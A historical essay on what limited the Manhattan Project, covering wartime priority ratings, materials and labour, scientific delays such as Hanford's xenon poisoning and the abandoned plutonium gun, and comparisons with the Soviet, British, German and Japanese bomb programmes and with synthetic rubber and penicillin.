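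A single office in Washington issued the project's AAA ratings and had to report each one within 24 hours. Its orders came with explicit warnings not to delay landing craft or aircraft unnecessarily. Between October 1942 and March 1946 it issued AAA ratings for just over $77 million of goods, about 4% of what the project spent. But from October 1944 to February 1945 the project accounted for 41% of all AAA orders in the country by value, against 23% for the rest of the Army.

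An AAA rating could also become useless if too many orders had it. In spring 1944 Thordarson Electric, a Chicago company that made transformers, had more than 100 AAA orders from different parts of the project. Each contractor insisted that its own job was the most important in the war. The company could no longer use the rating to decide what to make first, so officials from Washington had to schedule virtually its entire output for about a year.

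The War Production Board could also send a factory a directive, which ordered it to make a particular item at a particular time, regardless of its other orders. The Board issued several thousand directives for the Manhattan District, which believed that no other wartime programme had benefited from them as much. About 1,200 went to steel mills and foundries under a special series that only the project could use.

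### Silver, second-hand tools and uranium

The magnet coils at Y-12 needed a huge amount of metal. Taking that much copper, the obvious choice, would have seriously disrupted other war programmes, particularly the production of artillery shells. Silver conducts electricity at least as well, and the Treasury had plenty in storage. The first estimate was about 6,000 tons, but the total rose to about 14,700 tons as the plant grew. That silver was worth about $250 million, more than half of what Y-12 itself cost. The Treasury lent it on condition that the Army guarded it. Other war plants had borrowed silver before, but only in very small amounts.

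Machine tools were also scarce, and the project got some of them from existing stock. It acquired about 5,000 new tools and 4,000 used ones. Early in 1944 Los Alamos urgently needed seventy, including lathes, boring mills and grinders, but manufacturers quoted delivery times of four to six months. The Washington office learned that the military was cancelling contracts at the Brewster aircraft factory on Long Island, which had hundreds of tools. The office stationed an officer in the plant to stop anyone else from taking the tools it wanted, kept army trucks ready outside, and bargained with the Navy until it had all seventy. It also once assembled 80,000 pounds of stainless steel by buying two, three or four pieces at a time from warehouses. Nickel was less of a problem because Chrysler plated K-25's tanks with it.

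Much of the project's first uranium was also already in the United States. Edgar Sengier, who ran the Belgian mining company Union Minière, had shipped about 1,200 tons of exceptionally rich ore from the Congo to New York in 1940, and the Army bought it in September 1942. More came from the Congo, Canada, and the waste of vanadium mills in Colorado. The Army later bought some ore to keep it from other countries. At first, making the uranium pure enough for a reactor was harder than getting it. The Mallinckrodt Chemical Works in St Louis scaled up a laboratory method in 1942 and was soon making purified uranium oxide by the ton.

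### Electricity for Oak Ridge

The project chose its Tennessee site partly for the electricity. According to *TVA Goes to War*, planners wanted power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal agency that ran the region's dams, and cooling water from a river those dams kept from flooding. By mid-1945 the lines at Oak Ridge could deliver 310 megawatts, including 200 to Y-12.

Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours of electricity in August 1945, its busiest month of the war, or 0.9% of the roughly 22,700 million that the United States generated in an average month. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who headed the Manhattan District, later wrote that Oak Ridge had used one seventh of the country's electricity, and several editions of an official government history repeated the figure. In *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, the physicist Cameron Reed checked it against the records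 and found it far too high. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority alone, since Oak Ridge's 310 megawatts was about an eighth of the authority's capacity.

One per cent of the nation's electricity was a large load for one site, but the regional supply was growing quickly. The TVA's capacity rose from 1,493 megawatts in November 1942 to 2,507 in August 1945, an increase more than three times the full Oak Ridge load. The project also built its own power station beside K-25. Gosling describes the station as the largest steam-electric plant in the world, and the K-25 History Center's *Power House Area / S-50* lists it at 238 megawatts, compared with 132 for the TVA's nearby Norris Dam.

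At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, the concern was that the power supply might be interrupted. The War Production Board ordered the Bonneville Power Administration, its supplier, to serve Hanford before any other customer in an emergency, whatever its contracts said, but no such emergency occurred.

### Half a million workers

The project's workforce peaked at about 125,000 in June 1944, but about 500,000 people worked on it at some point, four times the peak workforce. Construction accounted for about two thirds of all person-years. Some of the turnover was normal for a building programme, because construction crews left when a plant was finished and operators took over, but many people also quit.

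The Manhattan District struggled to recruit and keep workers, partly because other employers were also short of them and paid well. In its volume on personnel, the District also blamed isolated sites, crowded transport, limited housing and unusually long construction work. Secrecy made recruiting harder, because rival programmes could advertise what they were doing. The District interviewed workers who were leaving, appealed to their patriotism, and tried to improve living conditions. Employers also refused a "certificate of availability" to workers who left while they were still needed. This was supposed to keep them from taking another job for sixty days.

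The government also gave the project first claim on labour. The District was the first to use a system in which the US Employment Service sent applicants to a particular employer before offering them any other work. Paid recruiters travelled the country looking for labourers. When the project ran short of electricians, it borrowed them from their employers for ninety days. The War Manpower Commission made other companies release machinists and toolmakers to the project, even when those companies protested that their own war work was urgent.

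Scientists had more bargaining power because the project could not succeed without them. The District considered many of their salary demands excessive but met them.

### Who had to wait

The transfer of machinists to the plant making K-25's gas pumps is the clearest example of what a high priority did. Allis-Chalmers was making the pumps at its Hawley plant in Wisconsin, and by July 1944 it was well behind despite AAA ratings and a frozen production schedule. After a conference that included the Navy and the Maritime Commission, the War Production Board ordered about 300 machinists to move to Hawley from the company's main plant. Hawley still had 4,880 pumps to make. The transfer did not increase the country's supply of machinists, so their work at the main plant had to wait or go to someone else.

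The project also competed with other programmes for valves. In summer 1944 it reserved about 95% of the alloy-steel machining capacity at the Duriron Company in Ohio. Programmes making high-octane petrol, chemicals for heavy ammunition and rayon cord for tyres also needed valves from the company. Because a factory's machine hours are fixed in the short run, a higher priority rating only changes whose valves it makes. Priority therefore relieved the project's shortages largely by passing them on to other programmes.

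It is uncertain how much those programmes lost. In January 1944 Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, told the War Production Board that the project's needs had not been large enough to interfere seriously with other important work. But he was asking for continued priority at the time, and according to the District's own history, the Board and the Army's supply command constantly complained about the disruption. Many of the last-minute orders came from contractors and scientists who knew they were working on the country's top job and assumed they would get whatever they asked for. The history names several of the rival programmes but does not estimate their losses.

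Some of the project's methods added to the total supply. The District found machinery and staff to enlarge several suppliers, and other war programmes benefited from the extra capacity. The Treasury's silver and the TVA's new generators also met needs that would otherwise have drawn on other users' supplies. But building capacity took time, and silver could not substitute for equipment such as pumps.

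Moving shortages around was tolerable because the project was small compared with the war. The bomb cost $1.89 billion, about 0.6% of the roughly $300 billion the United States spent on the war. The government could give a project of that size priority and still supply the rest of the war effort, though with delays. It could not have done the same for a programme that needed a fifth of the country's machinists. Even the bomb project could not take everything it needed. It had the President's backing and first claim on almost everything, but when it needed thousands of tons of copper, it borrowed silver instead and left the copper for shells.

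## When was the bomb delayed by ideas rather than by factories?

The shortages of pumps, copper and machinists delayed the project only after Groves took charge in September 1942. By then the American programme was almost three years old and had spent about $15 million, less than a hundredth of what it spent over the next three years. Factories had not delayed it, because it had asked them for almost nothing. This slow start is evidence that industrial capacity alone does not explain the bomb's timing, as are three later episodes: a reactor that shut itself down, a bomb design that did not work with Hanford's plutonium, and a separation method that the project gave up on and a small team later perfected.

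### The slow start, 1939 to 1942

Roosevelt set up the Advisory Committee on Uranium in October 1939, after an adviser briefed him on a letter from Albert Einstein warning that uranium bombs were conceivable. Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, chaired the committee. Its first report asked for four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide, the materials for an experimental reactor. Enrico Fermi, one of the physicists who wanted to build the reactor, thought at the time that a bomb was unlikely.

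In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a physicist in Paris, published an estimate of the critical mass, 44 tons, that gave reason to doubt a bomb was practical. In February 1940 Frisch and Peierls made the first estimate for the case that mattered, fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235. Their figure was far too low, but it made a bomb look practical.

American physicists had not done this calculation, and accounts differ on how much they understood. According to Gosling, they already knew that a bomb would need fast neutrons, but they could not test whether uranium-235 would sustain a fast chain reaction because they had no enriched samples. That would make the delay partly one of capacity. Ord thinks that the American programme did not consider a fast-neutron uranium bomb for two years, until the British told it about the idea. In *Trinity by the Numbers*, a history of computing at Los Alamos,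 Lewis (2021) found little or no American research on how neutrons spread through a mass of uranium before the British results arrived. The lack of samples explains little of the delay, because Frisch and Peierls had none either and assumed a value for the chance of fission.

In 1941 Vannevar Bush, who by then oversaw the uranium work, asked the National Academy of Sciences to review whether it could matter in the coming war. In May the academy's committee, led by the physicist Arthur Compton, predicted that the work would produce radioactive material to drop on an enemy by 1943, a reactor for warships in three or four years, and a bomb at an unknown date, certainly not before 1945. The committee discussed the bomb only in terms of slow neutrons. In a second review in July, the reviewers could not promise any immediate applications. Few officials would have asked the President for half a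 billion dollars on advice like that.

Days later, a draft of the MAUD report reached Bush and Conant through their liaison office in London. The British committee had concluded that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with fast neutrons, and that such a bomb could be ready in about two years and carried by existing aircraft. In Ord's telling, Briggs filed the report away and did not show it to the scientists until the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to ask why nobody had responded. This was bad management, but it accounts for three months of the three years at the very most. Bush and Conant already had the draft, and by 9 October Bush was briefing Roosevelt on the British findings.

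For the 21 months before July 1941, the American programme was held back by the lack of a scientific result that two people in Birmingham set out in a short memorandum. The United States had plenty of physicists who could have found it, but nobody in authority had told them to look. Karl Compton, Arthur's brother, complained to Bush that the British were ahead, though he thought them inferior in both numbers and ability. In June 1940 Bush had also barred foreign-born scientists from the committee, which excluded Fermi and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had been pressing for a bomb programme since 1939. Much of the blame for missing the result lies with how the government organised the search.

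The 14 months after July 1941 look more like a political and administrative delay. Roosevelt received the favourable third review at the end of November and did not reply until 19 January. When the Army took over in the summer of 1942, its first commander put off buying the Tennessee site that the scientists wanted. Groves moved to acquire it within two days of his appointment. Some of the science was also unsettled. Oppenheimer's theorists did not satisfy themselves that a gun-type bomb was feasible until a conference in Berkeley that summer, and they concluded that it might need up to six times as much material as some earlier estimates had suggested.

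The delay probably made the later shortages worse, because plants ordered in 1940 would have faced far less competition from other war work for pumps and machinists.

### Why Hanford was cheaper, and how it nearly failed

Hanford had cost $390 million by the end of 1945. This was 39% of the cost of the three uranium separation plants, or about a third if the uranium total includes Oak Ridge's headquarters and utilities. By August 1945, Hanford had supplied the plutonium for a test and a bomb, while the uranium plants had supplied enough uranium for one bomb.

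Most of the saving came from separating plutonium chemically in tanks, whereas K-25 needed thousands of stages to enrich uranium. Each bomb also needed less fissile material. The plutonium route used more natural uranium, about 500 tonnes for several bombs, but ore was cheap compared with enrichment. Nobody could have planned a plutonium plant in 1939, because Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley did not identify plutonium until February 1941.

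Turning plutonium production into an industrial process was still a huge job. The design for each reactor called for 200 tons of uranium, 1,200 tons of graphite and 75,000 gallons of cooling water a minute. The chemical plants, which scaled up Seaborg's laboratory process about a billion times, were 800 feet long. Their operators worked by remote control behind thick concrete, watching through periscopes and television monitors. But Hanford, unlike Y-12, had a pilot plant. DuPont, the chemical company that built Hanford, had insisted on a pilot reactor and separation plant at Oak Ridge, which started up in November 1943. When the pilot plant showed that one of the chemicals did not suit a late step in the process, DuPont used a different one for that step at Hanford.

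The first Hanford reactor stopped working within two days of starting up. Operators started it just after midnight on 27 September 1944 and ran it at a higher power than any reactor had reached before. After three hours the power began to fall, and by the evening of the 28th the reaction had stopped. By the next morning it had restarted, climbed to the previous day's level, and begun to fall again. Xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had built up while the reactor ran and stopped the reaction, then decayed after the shutdown until the reaction could resume. Nobody had noticed the problem during the pilot reactor's ten months of operation.

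DuPont's engineers had given the reactor many extra fuel tubes, over the objections of scientists who thought the company too cautious. Filling these tubes raised the power enough to overcome the xenon. The first irradiated uranium came out on Christmas Day, and Los Alamos received its first plutonium on 2 February 1945.

Without the spare tubes, DuPont might have had to rebuild the reactor. The original had taken about seven months to build, starting in February 1944, so a rebuild at the same pace would have delayed the first plutonium until September 1945, after the war had ended. This is a pessimistic guess, because the second reactor was still unfinished and engineers could perhaps have altered it instead.

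Nobody at DuPont had predicted the xenon, but the company had built a bigger reactor than the calculations required in case they were wrong. The spare capacity was enough to compensate for the xenon's effect.

### The plutonium bomb that would not work

Two months earlier, Los Alamos had run into a problem that spare capacity could not have solved. The laboratory had hoped to use a gun-type design for plutonium as well as uranium. In such a bomb, a stray neutron can start the chain reaction before the pieces have fully come together, causing the bomb to fizzle. Some of the plutonium-239 in a running reactor absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which emits neutrons spontaneously. Seaborg had warned of this, and in 1944 measurements on plutonium from the Oak Ridge reactor confirmed it. No gun could bring the pieces together fast enough. On 17 July the project abandoned the plutonium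 gun, even though its field tests that spring had gone well.

Groves could not solve this problem by spending more money. Plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 are chemically identical and differ by only one unit of mass, while uranium-235 and uranium-238 differ by three, so separating the plutonium isotopes would have needed a plant even harder to build than K-25. Hanford's first reactor was almost complete and would soon make a material that no existing bomb design could use.

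Los Alamos already had a neglected idea, implosion, which squeezes the material inwards from all sides. Theorists at the 1942 Berkeley conference heard a proposal for an early version but preferred the gun because it was more straightforward. Seth Neddermeyer then worked on implosion at Los Alamos with low priority and poor results. Late in 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann visited and gave the laboratory reasons to take it more seriously, and George Kistiakowsky, an explosives expert, joined the work. After the July decision, Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion. Robert Bacher led a new division for the device and Kistiakowsky another for the explosives, while Hans Bethe continued to run the theoretical work.

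Few people had the expertise for the job because hardly anyone had tried to use explosives to compress a solid object evenly. The scientists also had too little plutonium to learn by trial and error, so they had to calculate much of what would happen, using equations that had no exact solution. Theorists had to find approximations that were quick enough to compute and accurate enough to trust. Lewis points out that before the war they had mostly avoided problems that needed so much arithmetic. A group of people with desk calculators, many of them scientists' wives, did much of this work.

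Ord believes that implosion probably could not have succeeded in time without von Neumann, Kistiakowsky and the physicist Edward Teller. Teller's inclusion is debatable because, by Gosling's account, Oppenheimer let him concentrate on the hydrogen bomb, and Peierls replaced him in the theoretical group from mid-1944. But if replacing him took a physicist of Peierls's calibre, such expertise was clearly scarce.

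The United States tested the implosion device on 16 July 1945, a day short of a year after abandoning the plutonium gun. It is harder to say how long the problem delayed the bomb. Los Alamos had no plutonium from Hanford until February 1945, and a gun would have needed more of it than implosion did. A working plutonium gun might have saved some months, or very little time. Ord suggests that ignorance may have helped, because the project's leaders might have given up on plutonium if they had understood the problem from the start.

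### The centrifuge

Another possibility is that the project could have avoided building the uranium plants. A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride at high speed. The heavier molecules collect near the wall and the lighter ones near the centre, where they can be drawn off. In 1941 this was the favoured American enrichment method and had nearly four times as much funding as gaseous diffusion.

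The leading expert on the centrifuge was Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia, who had already used one to separate isotopes of chlorine. The Department of Energy's *Centrifuges* describes how the method's prospects worsened. Early in 1942 the planners expected a plant producing 100 grams of uranium-235 a day to need 6,000 machines. By the autumn Beams's centrifuge had achieved only 60% of the separation that theory predicted, and the estimate had risen to as many as 25,000. Westinghouse's full-size model vibrated violently at certain speeds, its seals leaked, and its motors, shafts and bearings kept failing. The project left the centrifuge out of its production plans in November 1942, paid for limited research for another year, and ended the work in January 1944.

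According to the History News Network's *Who Invented the Centrifuge?*, Max Steenbeck and Gernot Zippe got the centrifuge to work after the war, as prisoners in the Soviet Union on a team of about 60 experts. Ord says the modern centrifuge is about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. This figure probably refers to electricity used per unit of separative work rather than the full cost of a plant.

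In "The End of Manhattan" (2012), R. Scott Kemp, a researcher at Princeton, argued that the Americans could have had the later Soviet gas centrifuge during the war. According to Wellerstein's summary in *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), the Soviet team balanced the rotor on a needle-like point, let it find its own axis instead of forcing it to stay on one, and drove it with electromagnetic fields. These changes solved nearly all the mechanical problems and needed no special materials, and most of the techniques dated from around 1900. Kemp therefore blames the wartime failure on "a preliminary design that was never developed to its fullest possible extent", rather than on the manufacturing of the day. If he is right, the enormous plants at Oak Ridge were needed partly because the Americans missed this design.

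Wellerstein thinks the project's management contributed. Groves backed several methods at once, but each usually had one leading scientist, so that person's mistake could make the method fail. The centrifuge only partly fits this account, because a group at Columbia and engineers at Westinghouse were developing it as well as Beams. Ord's explanation is that the wartime teams committed too early to one basic design and made only small adjustments to it. Groves did better with the K-25 barrier, where he paid for two competing versions until one worked.

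The wartime records partly support Kemp, since the centrifuge clearly had some promise when the project dropped it. Reed found in *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project* that by early 1944 pilot machines had come close to the enrichment that theory predicted, and a full-size prototype had run at near-production speed. Some of those involved still thought the centrifuge was ahead of gaseous diffusion, and one letter Reed quotes called for cutting back K-25.

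It is much less certain that a better centrifuge would have produced an earlier bomb. All the parts of a solution existed, but that doesn't mean anyone would have combined them in time. Steenbeck and Zippe's team did not succeed until the early 1950s, and the Americans had less than four years between their first wartime funding in 1940 and the end of the project. The centrifuge would also have needed factories. Reed reports an estimate from the end of 1943 that 30,000 machines would be producing 0.4 kilograms a day by December 1945. Those machines were of the old design, but any centrifuge plant would have needed thousands of precise, fast-moving parts from an industry already short of machinists.

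Kemp's argument is therefore stronger on cost than on timing. With a better design, the United States could eventually have enriched uranium much more cheaply, but probably not before August 1945. After the war, it was less interested in finding out because it had already built other plants. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp 2009) describes how American officials decided that centrifuges were not a viable alternative to the existing diffusion plants, and how spies learned of the Soviet progress five years later. In 1958 Zippe came to Beams's university to demonstrate the centrifuge.

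### Scarce scientists and low salaries

Ord warns that science's small share of the bomb's cost understates the difficulty of anything that depends on insight, because scientists were cheap to hire but very hard to find. The project's budget does not show how long the work would have taken without them.

Nobody kept a proper count, but the Atomic Heritage Foundation, cited by Ord, estimates that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, a third to a half of them at Los Alamos. They made up at most 2% of the project's roughly half a million workers. The United States had so many good physicists partly because its universities were well funded and partly because Hitler had driven Jewish scientists out of Europe. Even so, the shortage affected the plants as well as the laboratories. DuPont lacked the expertise to run the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge by itself. Arthur Compton,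 whose Chicago laboratory had designed the Hanford reactors, at first refused to run it because he was also short of technical staff.

Other war work needed the same people. Oppenheimer spent the first three months of 1943 travelling the country to recruit for Los Alamos, and two of the physicists he most wanted, Bacher and Isidor Rabi, were working on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Both objected to doing research under military command. Groves and Conant had to promise in writing that the laboratory would remain civilian through 1943. Bacher accepted on the understanding that he would resign the moment the Army took over. Rabi never moved to Los Alamos and served only as a consultant.

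## How far did other countries get with the same science?

Five countries worked on an atomic bomb during the Second World War: the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan. They started from the same published physics. Otto Hahn announced the discovery of fission almost immediately, and in April 1939 a French team published measurements showing that a chain reaction was possible. Only the United States had a bomb by 1945. The other four did not build plants on the American scale during the war, so they help show what scientific knowledge could achieve without factories, and what happened when the knowledge was also missing.

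Ord calls the other countries' efforts something of a natural experiment. By his account, Germany gave its programme moderate backing in 1939, Britain in 1940, and Japan in 1941, when it quickly assembled about 100 researchers. The Soviet Union began in 1939 but cut the work back after the German invasion of 1941. When it resumed serious work in 1943, it had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

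The programmes also differed in what they knew. The table follows Ord's account and omits Japan, which the account covers too briefly. The third row concerns reactor layout. A uniform mixture of natural uranium and moderator cannot sustain a chain reaction, but lumps of uranium spaced through the moderator, called a lattice, can.

| Idea | United States | Britain | Soviet Union | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
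| A uranium bomb needs fast neutrons | 1941, from Britain | 1940 | Yes | Probably never |
| Reactors can make plutonium for a bomb | May 1940 | Early 1941 | March 1943, from spies | July 1940 |
| A lattice is the best reactor layout | July 1939 | No date given | 1943, after a hint from spies | First tried February 1945 |
| Graphite works as a moderator | Yes | Not until the US corrected it | Yes, 1940 | Never |

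No country worked out all four by itself.

### The Soviet Union

Soviet spies had their first big success in September 1941, when John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of the MAUD report. American scientists learned of its contents at about the same time. In March 1943 spies reported that reactors could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium for a bomb. Soviet physicists had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, and had concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium. Once they knew that others were managing without it, they almost at once thought of arranging the uranium in a lattice within the moderator.

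They may have been less mistaken than this suggests. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) quotes an account in which Igor Kurchatov told a conference in 1940 that ordinary uranium would work with heavy water. But the Soviet Union produced no heavy water, so the hint about natural uranium was still valuable.

Kurchatov's new laboratory in Moscow opened in April 1943 with 20 kilograms of uranium and two lathes. By the following spring he was reporting that its theoretical work was complete but that it could not move on to practical work without uranium. In September 1944, after a month reading about 3,000 pages of new material on the foreign programmes, he wrote to Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police. He told Beria that the Soviet position was still unsatisfactory, and worst in raw materials and isotope separation.

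*German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) reports that the Soviet laboratory had only seven tons of uranium oxide in May 1945. Its first experimental reactor would need 46 tons of uranium, and the first plutonium production reactor would need 150.

The Soviet Union found most of this uranium in Germany. Two of Kurchatov's physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, learned that a company had shipped several hundred tons of uranium to a town called Neustadt. The Soviet zone had ten towns of that name, and in the tenth they searched, they found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in barrels at a leather tannery. Another group found nearly 100 tons at a bombed factory in Oranienburg. Kurchatov later put the total at 300 tons of oxide and other compounds, enough to start both reactors.

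Kurchatov's estimate that the German uranium saved a year comes second-hand, from Khariton, but it is plausible. Kurchatov expected graphite reactors to produce plutonium a year sooner than heavy-water reactors. But a graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes of uranium, while Ord puts the figure for a heavy-water reactor at one or two. Without the German uranium, Kurchatov might have had to build a heavy-water reactor instead or wait for Soviet mines. The Soviet Union had uranium of its own but had not yet mined enough. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) traces the origins of the Soviet bomb to a radium mine in Central Asia rather than to spies.

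The bombing of Hiroshima removed the last political obstacle to a Soviet bomb. Stalin ordered a crash programme, and on 20 August 1945 the government set up a special committee under Beria to run it. By October the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, had supplied a very detailed description of the implosion bomb. The programme now had a design, uranium and the full support of the state, but it took almost four more years to test its first bomb.

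Construction took up most of that time. The experimental reactor achieved a chain reaction on 25 December 1946. The production reactor, in the Urals, reached full power in June 1948. The plant that extracted plutonium from its fuel opened that December, and the one that turned the plutonium into metal opened in February 1949. There was enough plutonium for a bomb by mid-1949, and the test took place on 29 August. The Nuclear Museum mentions difficulties with both uranium enrichment and plutonium production in the years after the first chain reaction, although captured German specialists were helping with enrichment.

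Nagamiya dates the first American chain reaction, in Chicago, to 2 December 1942. The United States tested a bomb just over 31 months later. The Soviet Union took 32 months to get from its own first chain reaction to a test, even though it already had the implosion design that Los Alamos had struggled to produce. This suggests that reactors and chemical plants set the pace of the last stage in both countries. The stolen design may still have saved time, since Soviet industry took only slightly longer while recovering from an invasion and learning to make pure graphite and uranium metal in bulk. Without the design, the bomb might not have been ready when the plutonium was.

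Espionage is usually credited with saving the Soviet bomb programme one to two years. Kovalchuk and her colleagues accept about one year, but they work at the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's laboratory, which has a reason to emphasise what its own physicists did. The two-year estimate comes from the historian Richard Rhodes and rests mainly on the Soviet Union learning about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945, when the US government published the Smyth Report. That was a head start of 29 months, but Kurchatov's laboratory had little uranium and few staff for most of that period, so the time saved was probably a good deal shorter.

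The Smyth Report accidentally revealed one secret. Its first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, the effect that had stopped the first Hanford reactor, but the Americans cut the sentence from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

### Britain

In the summer of 1941, Britain had the best theory of any country but no plant in which to use it. Nagamiya writes that German bombing and strained finances made it impractical to build large enrichment plants in Britain. The government therefore relied increasingly on American industry, and British scientists went to work at Los Alamos. They returned knowing a great deal about how to build a bomb, but Britain did not test one until October 1952.

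Politics accounts for part of this wait. In 1946 the US Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act (the McMahon Act), which ended the sharing of nuclear secrets even with Britain. The British government did not decide to build its own bomb until January 1947. That was about 17 months after Hiroshima, and almost six years of the seven-year wait remained.

The political and industrial causes are hard to separate any further, because a political decision in Washington created an industrial problem for Britain. The McMahon Act also barred exports of fissile material, so Britain could not get plutonium from Hanford and had to build its own reactors and chemical plant.

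The war damaged the Soviet Union much more than Britain, but the all-out Soviet programme produced a bomb nearly two years faster than the British one. The most likely reason is that Stalin put the bomb ahead of almost everything else, which would have been harder for an elected government with a country to rebuild.

### Germany

Historians agree that Germany came nowhere near a bomb, but they have argued for decades about why. One explanation is that its physicists made mistakes with their reactors. As well as rejecting graphite, they arranged the uranium in layers for most of their experiments. They first tried a lattice in February 1945, and it came very close to a chain reaction a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. Heavy water was scarce, and Ord finds it unclear whether enough ever reached Germany to support a plutonium programme. Uranium was much easier to get, because Germany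 had occupied Belgium, which held more than 1,000 tons of uranium concentrate. The Soviet Union later relied on what remained in German stores.

Even with a working reactor, Germany would still have had most of the job to do, as the United States found after 1942. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, puts more weight on the state's decision not to attempt the rest. While Germany seemed to be winning, it had little need for a new weapon. When the war turned against it in early 1942, the Army Ordnance Office concentrated on projects that could help soon and handed the uranium work to the civilian Reich Research Council. *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2025), Reed's review of Walker's latest book (2024), picks out the period from autumn 1941 to mid-1942, when both sides considered much the same question. The Germans decided that a bomb was too difficult to finish during the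 war, while the Americans decided that it might be decisive if the war went on long enough.

Walker thinks that the German scientists did all they could with the resources they had. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler's Atomic Bomb”?*, disagree sharply. They argue that nobody in Germany ever started a bomb programme. No German scientist worked out how a bomb would function in the way that Frisch and Peierls had, and no official asked for such an analysis. Part of their evidence comes from Farm Hall, the English country house where British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured German scientists as they heard about Hiroshima. The transcripts show that the scientists knew surprisingly little about nuclear weapons. Walker attributes Werner Heisenberg's mistakes there to temporary confusion.

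Walker also says that by the summer of 1942 nobody in Britain or the United States had a comprehensive understanding of bomb physics either. Reed objects that British and American reports had by then dealt with critical mass, explosive yield and premature detonation. Reed's argument is stronger, because although the Allied figures were often wrong, the basic design was right and good enough to persuade two governments.

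Germany's spending on the V-2 rocket weakens the last explanation, that the country could not have afforded a bomb whatever its scientists knew. The V-2 cost about 2 billion marks, which Popp and colleagues estimate was about as heavy a burden on the German economy as the Manhattan Project was on the American one. The uranium project received an estimated 10 million marks, one two-hundredth as much. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, launched the V-2 programme only after becoming convinced, in June 1942, that an atomic bomb was futile.

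At their paper's exchange rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar, the V-2 cost about $800 million, enough to pay for Hanford twice but not for Oak Ridge, which cost about $1.2 billion. (The paper calls Oak Ridge three times as expensive as the V-2, but by these figures it was one and a half times.) Electricity would have been less of an obstacle than money. Y-12 used 1.85 billion kilowatt-hours between November 1943 and September 1945, a little over 1% of what Germany would have generated in that time at its 1943 rate.

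Popp and colleagues conclude that a uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach, but that with luck a few plutonium bombs might have been ready in 1944 if Germany had begun an aggressive programme by about mid-1940. That is a demanding condition, because Frisch and Peierls had written their memorandum only that spring, and Germany was defeating France and had no obvious reason to prepare for a long war. By 1942 the judgement that a bomb would come too late was correct, since the American project took three years from that summer and Germany surrendered sooner.

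These explanations are more compatible than their supporters' dispute makes them seem. Without a sound estimate of the critical mass, German physicists could not tell officials that a bomb might be small enough to be practical. Officials therefore had little reason to pay for factories, and without them the programme never got far enough to discover its other mistakes.

### Japan

The Japanese programme is the hardest to judge because so few of its records survive. *The “Kuroda Papers”* (Rider, Hehl and Injerd, 2017) translates some of them, a set of notes on four meetings between July 1943 and November 1944. Ord names uranium as a significant constraint for Japan, as it was for the Soviet Union, but Japan had no conquered stockpile to use. A German submarine carrying uranium surrendered to American forces after Hitler's death.

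More ore would not have taken Japan's programme very far. A hundred researchers could study isotope separation, but carrying it out at Oak Ridge had taken tens of thousands of workers, and Japan was losing a war against a much larger economy. *Wartime Nuclear Weapons Research in Germany and Japan* (Grunden, Walker and Yamazaki, 2005) explains why each country's project went no further by examining both institutional support and the scientists' own performance. The American writer Robert Wilcox has claimed that Japan successfully tested a bomb at Hungnam, in what is now North Korea, on 12 August 1945. According to the History News Network, he relied on an interview with a Japanese counter-intelligence agent, and Grunden doubts the story. A test would have required enough fissile material for a bomb, and it is very hard to see where Japan could have got it.

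### What can five cases show?

The Soviet Union and Britain both had the essential ideas by the end of 1945 but still took years to build a bomb, which is good evidence that knowledge was not enough. Germany never got far enough for its industry to be the obstacle, because its scientists had not shown anyone what to build. Small errors in the dates would not change either conclusion.

Beyond that, the comparison supports far fewer conclusions than it seems to. The five programmes were not independent. The Americans learned from the British, who then joined them, and the Soviet Union copied both. The programmes also differed, often all at once, in wealth, war damage, access to uranium and how much their governments cared. Germany and Japan lost the war before anyone could find out whether their factories could have done the job. Later programmes are no easier to interpret. France tested its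 first bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, 15 and 19 years after the Smyth Report, but each gap includes years when the government was not seriously trying to build one.

Political commitment is especially hard to treat as a separate cause, because it often followed from knowledge, as in Washington after the MAUD report and in Moscow after Hiroshima.

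## Were synthetic rubber and penicillin limited by production too?

Synthetic rubber and penicillin are the wartime programmes that writers most often compare with the bomb. The United States made almost none of either in 1941 and was mass-producing both by 1944.

| Year | GR-S synthetic rubber (long tons) | Penicillin (billion units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 230 | |
| 1942 | 3,721 | |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 21 |
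| 1944 | 670,268 | 1,633 |
| 1945 | 756,042 | 7,052 |

Output of GR-S, the general-purpose rubber that the government made for tyres, rose about 200-fold in three years, and penicillin output rose about 340-fold in two. Nearly all the growth in rubber came from building factories to a known recipe. Penicillin needed factories too, but it also needed a better mould and a better way to grow it. The GR-S figure for 1941 comes from American Affairs, those from 1942 onward come from PSLC, an educational site about polymers, and the penicillin figures come from HistoryNet. American Affairs also puts 1945 rubber output at over a million tons, which is hard to reconcile with PSLC's figure even if the American Affairs figure includes other synthetic rubbers.

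### A known recipe and no factories

Japan's conquest of Southeast Asia cut off 97% of the American rubber supply in early 1942 (Field, 2026, *The World War II US Rubber Famine*). The stockpile peaked that April at 634,000 long tons, less than ten months' consumption at the 1941 rate. About 70% of rubber went into tyres, for which there was no good substitute.

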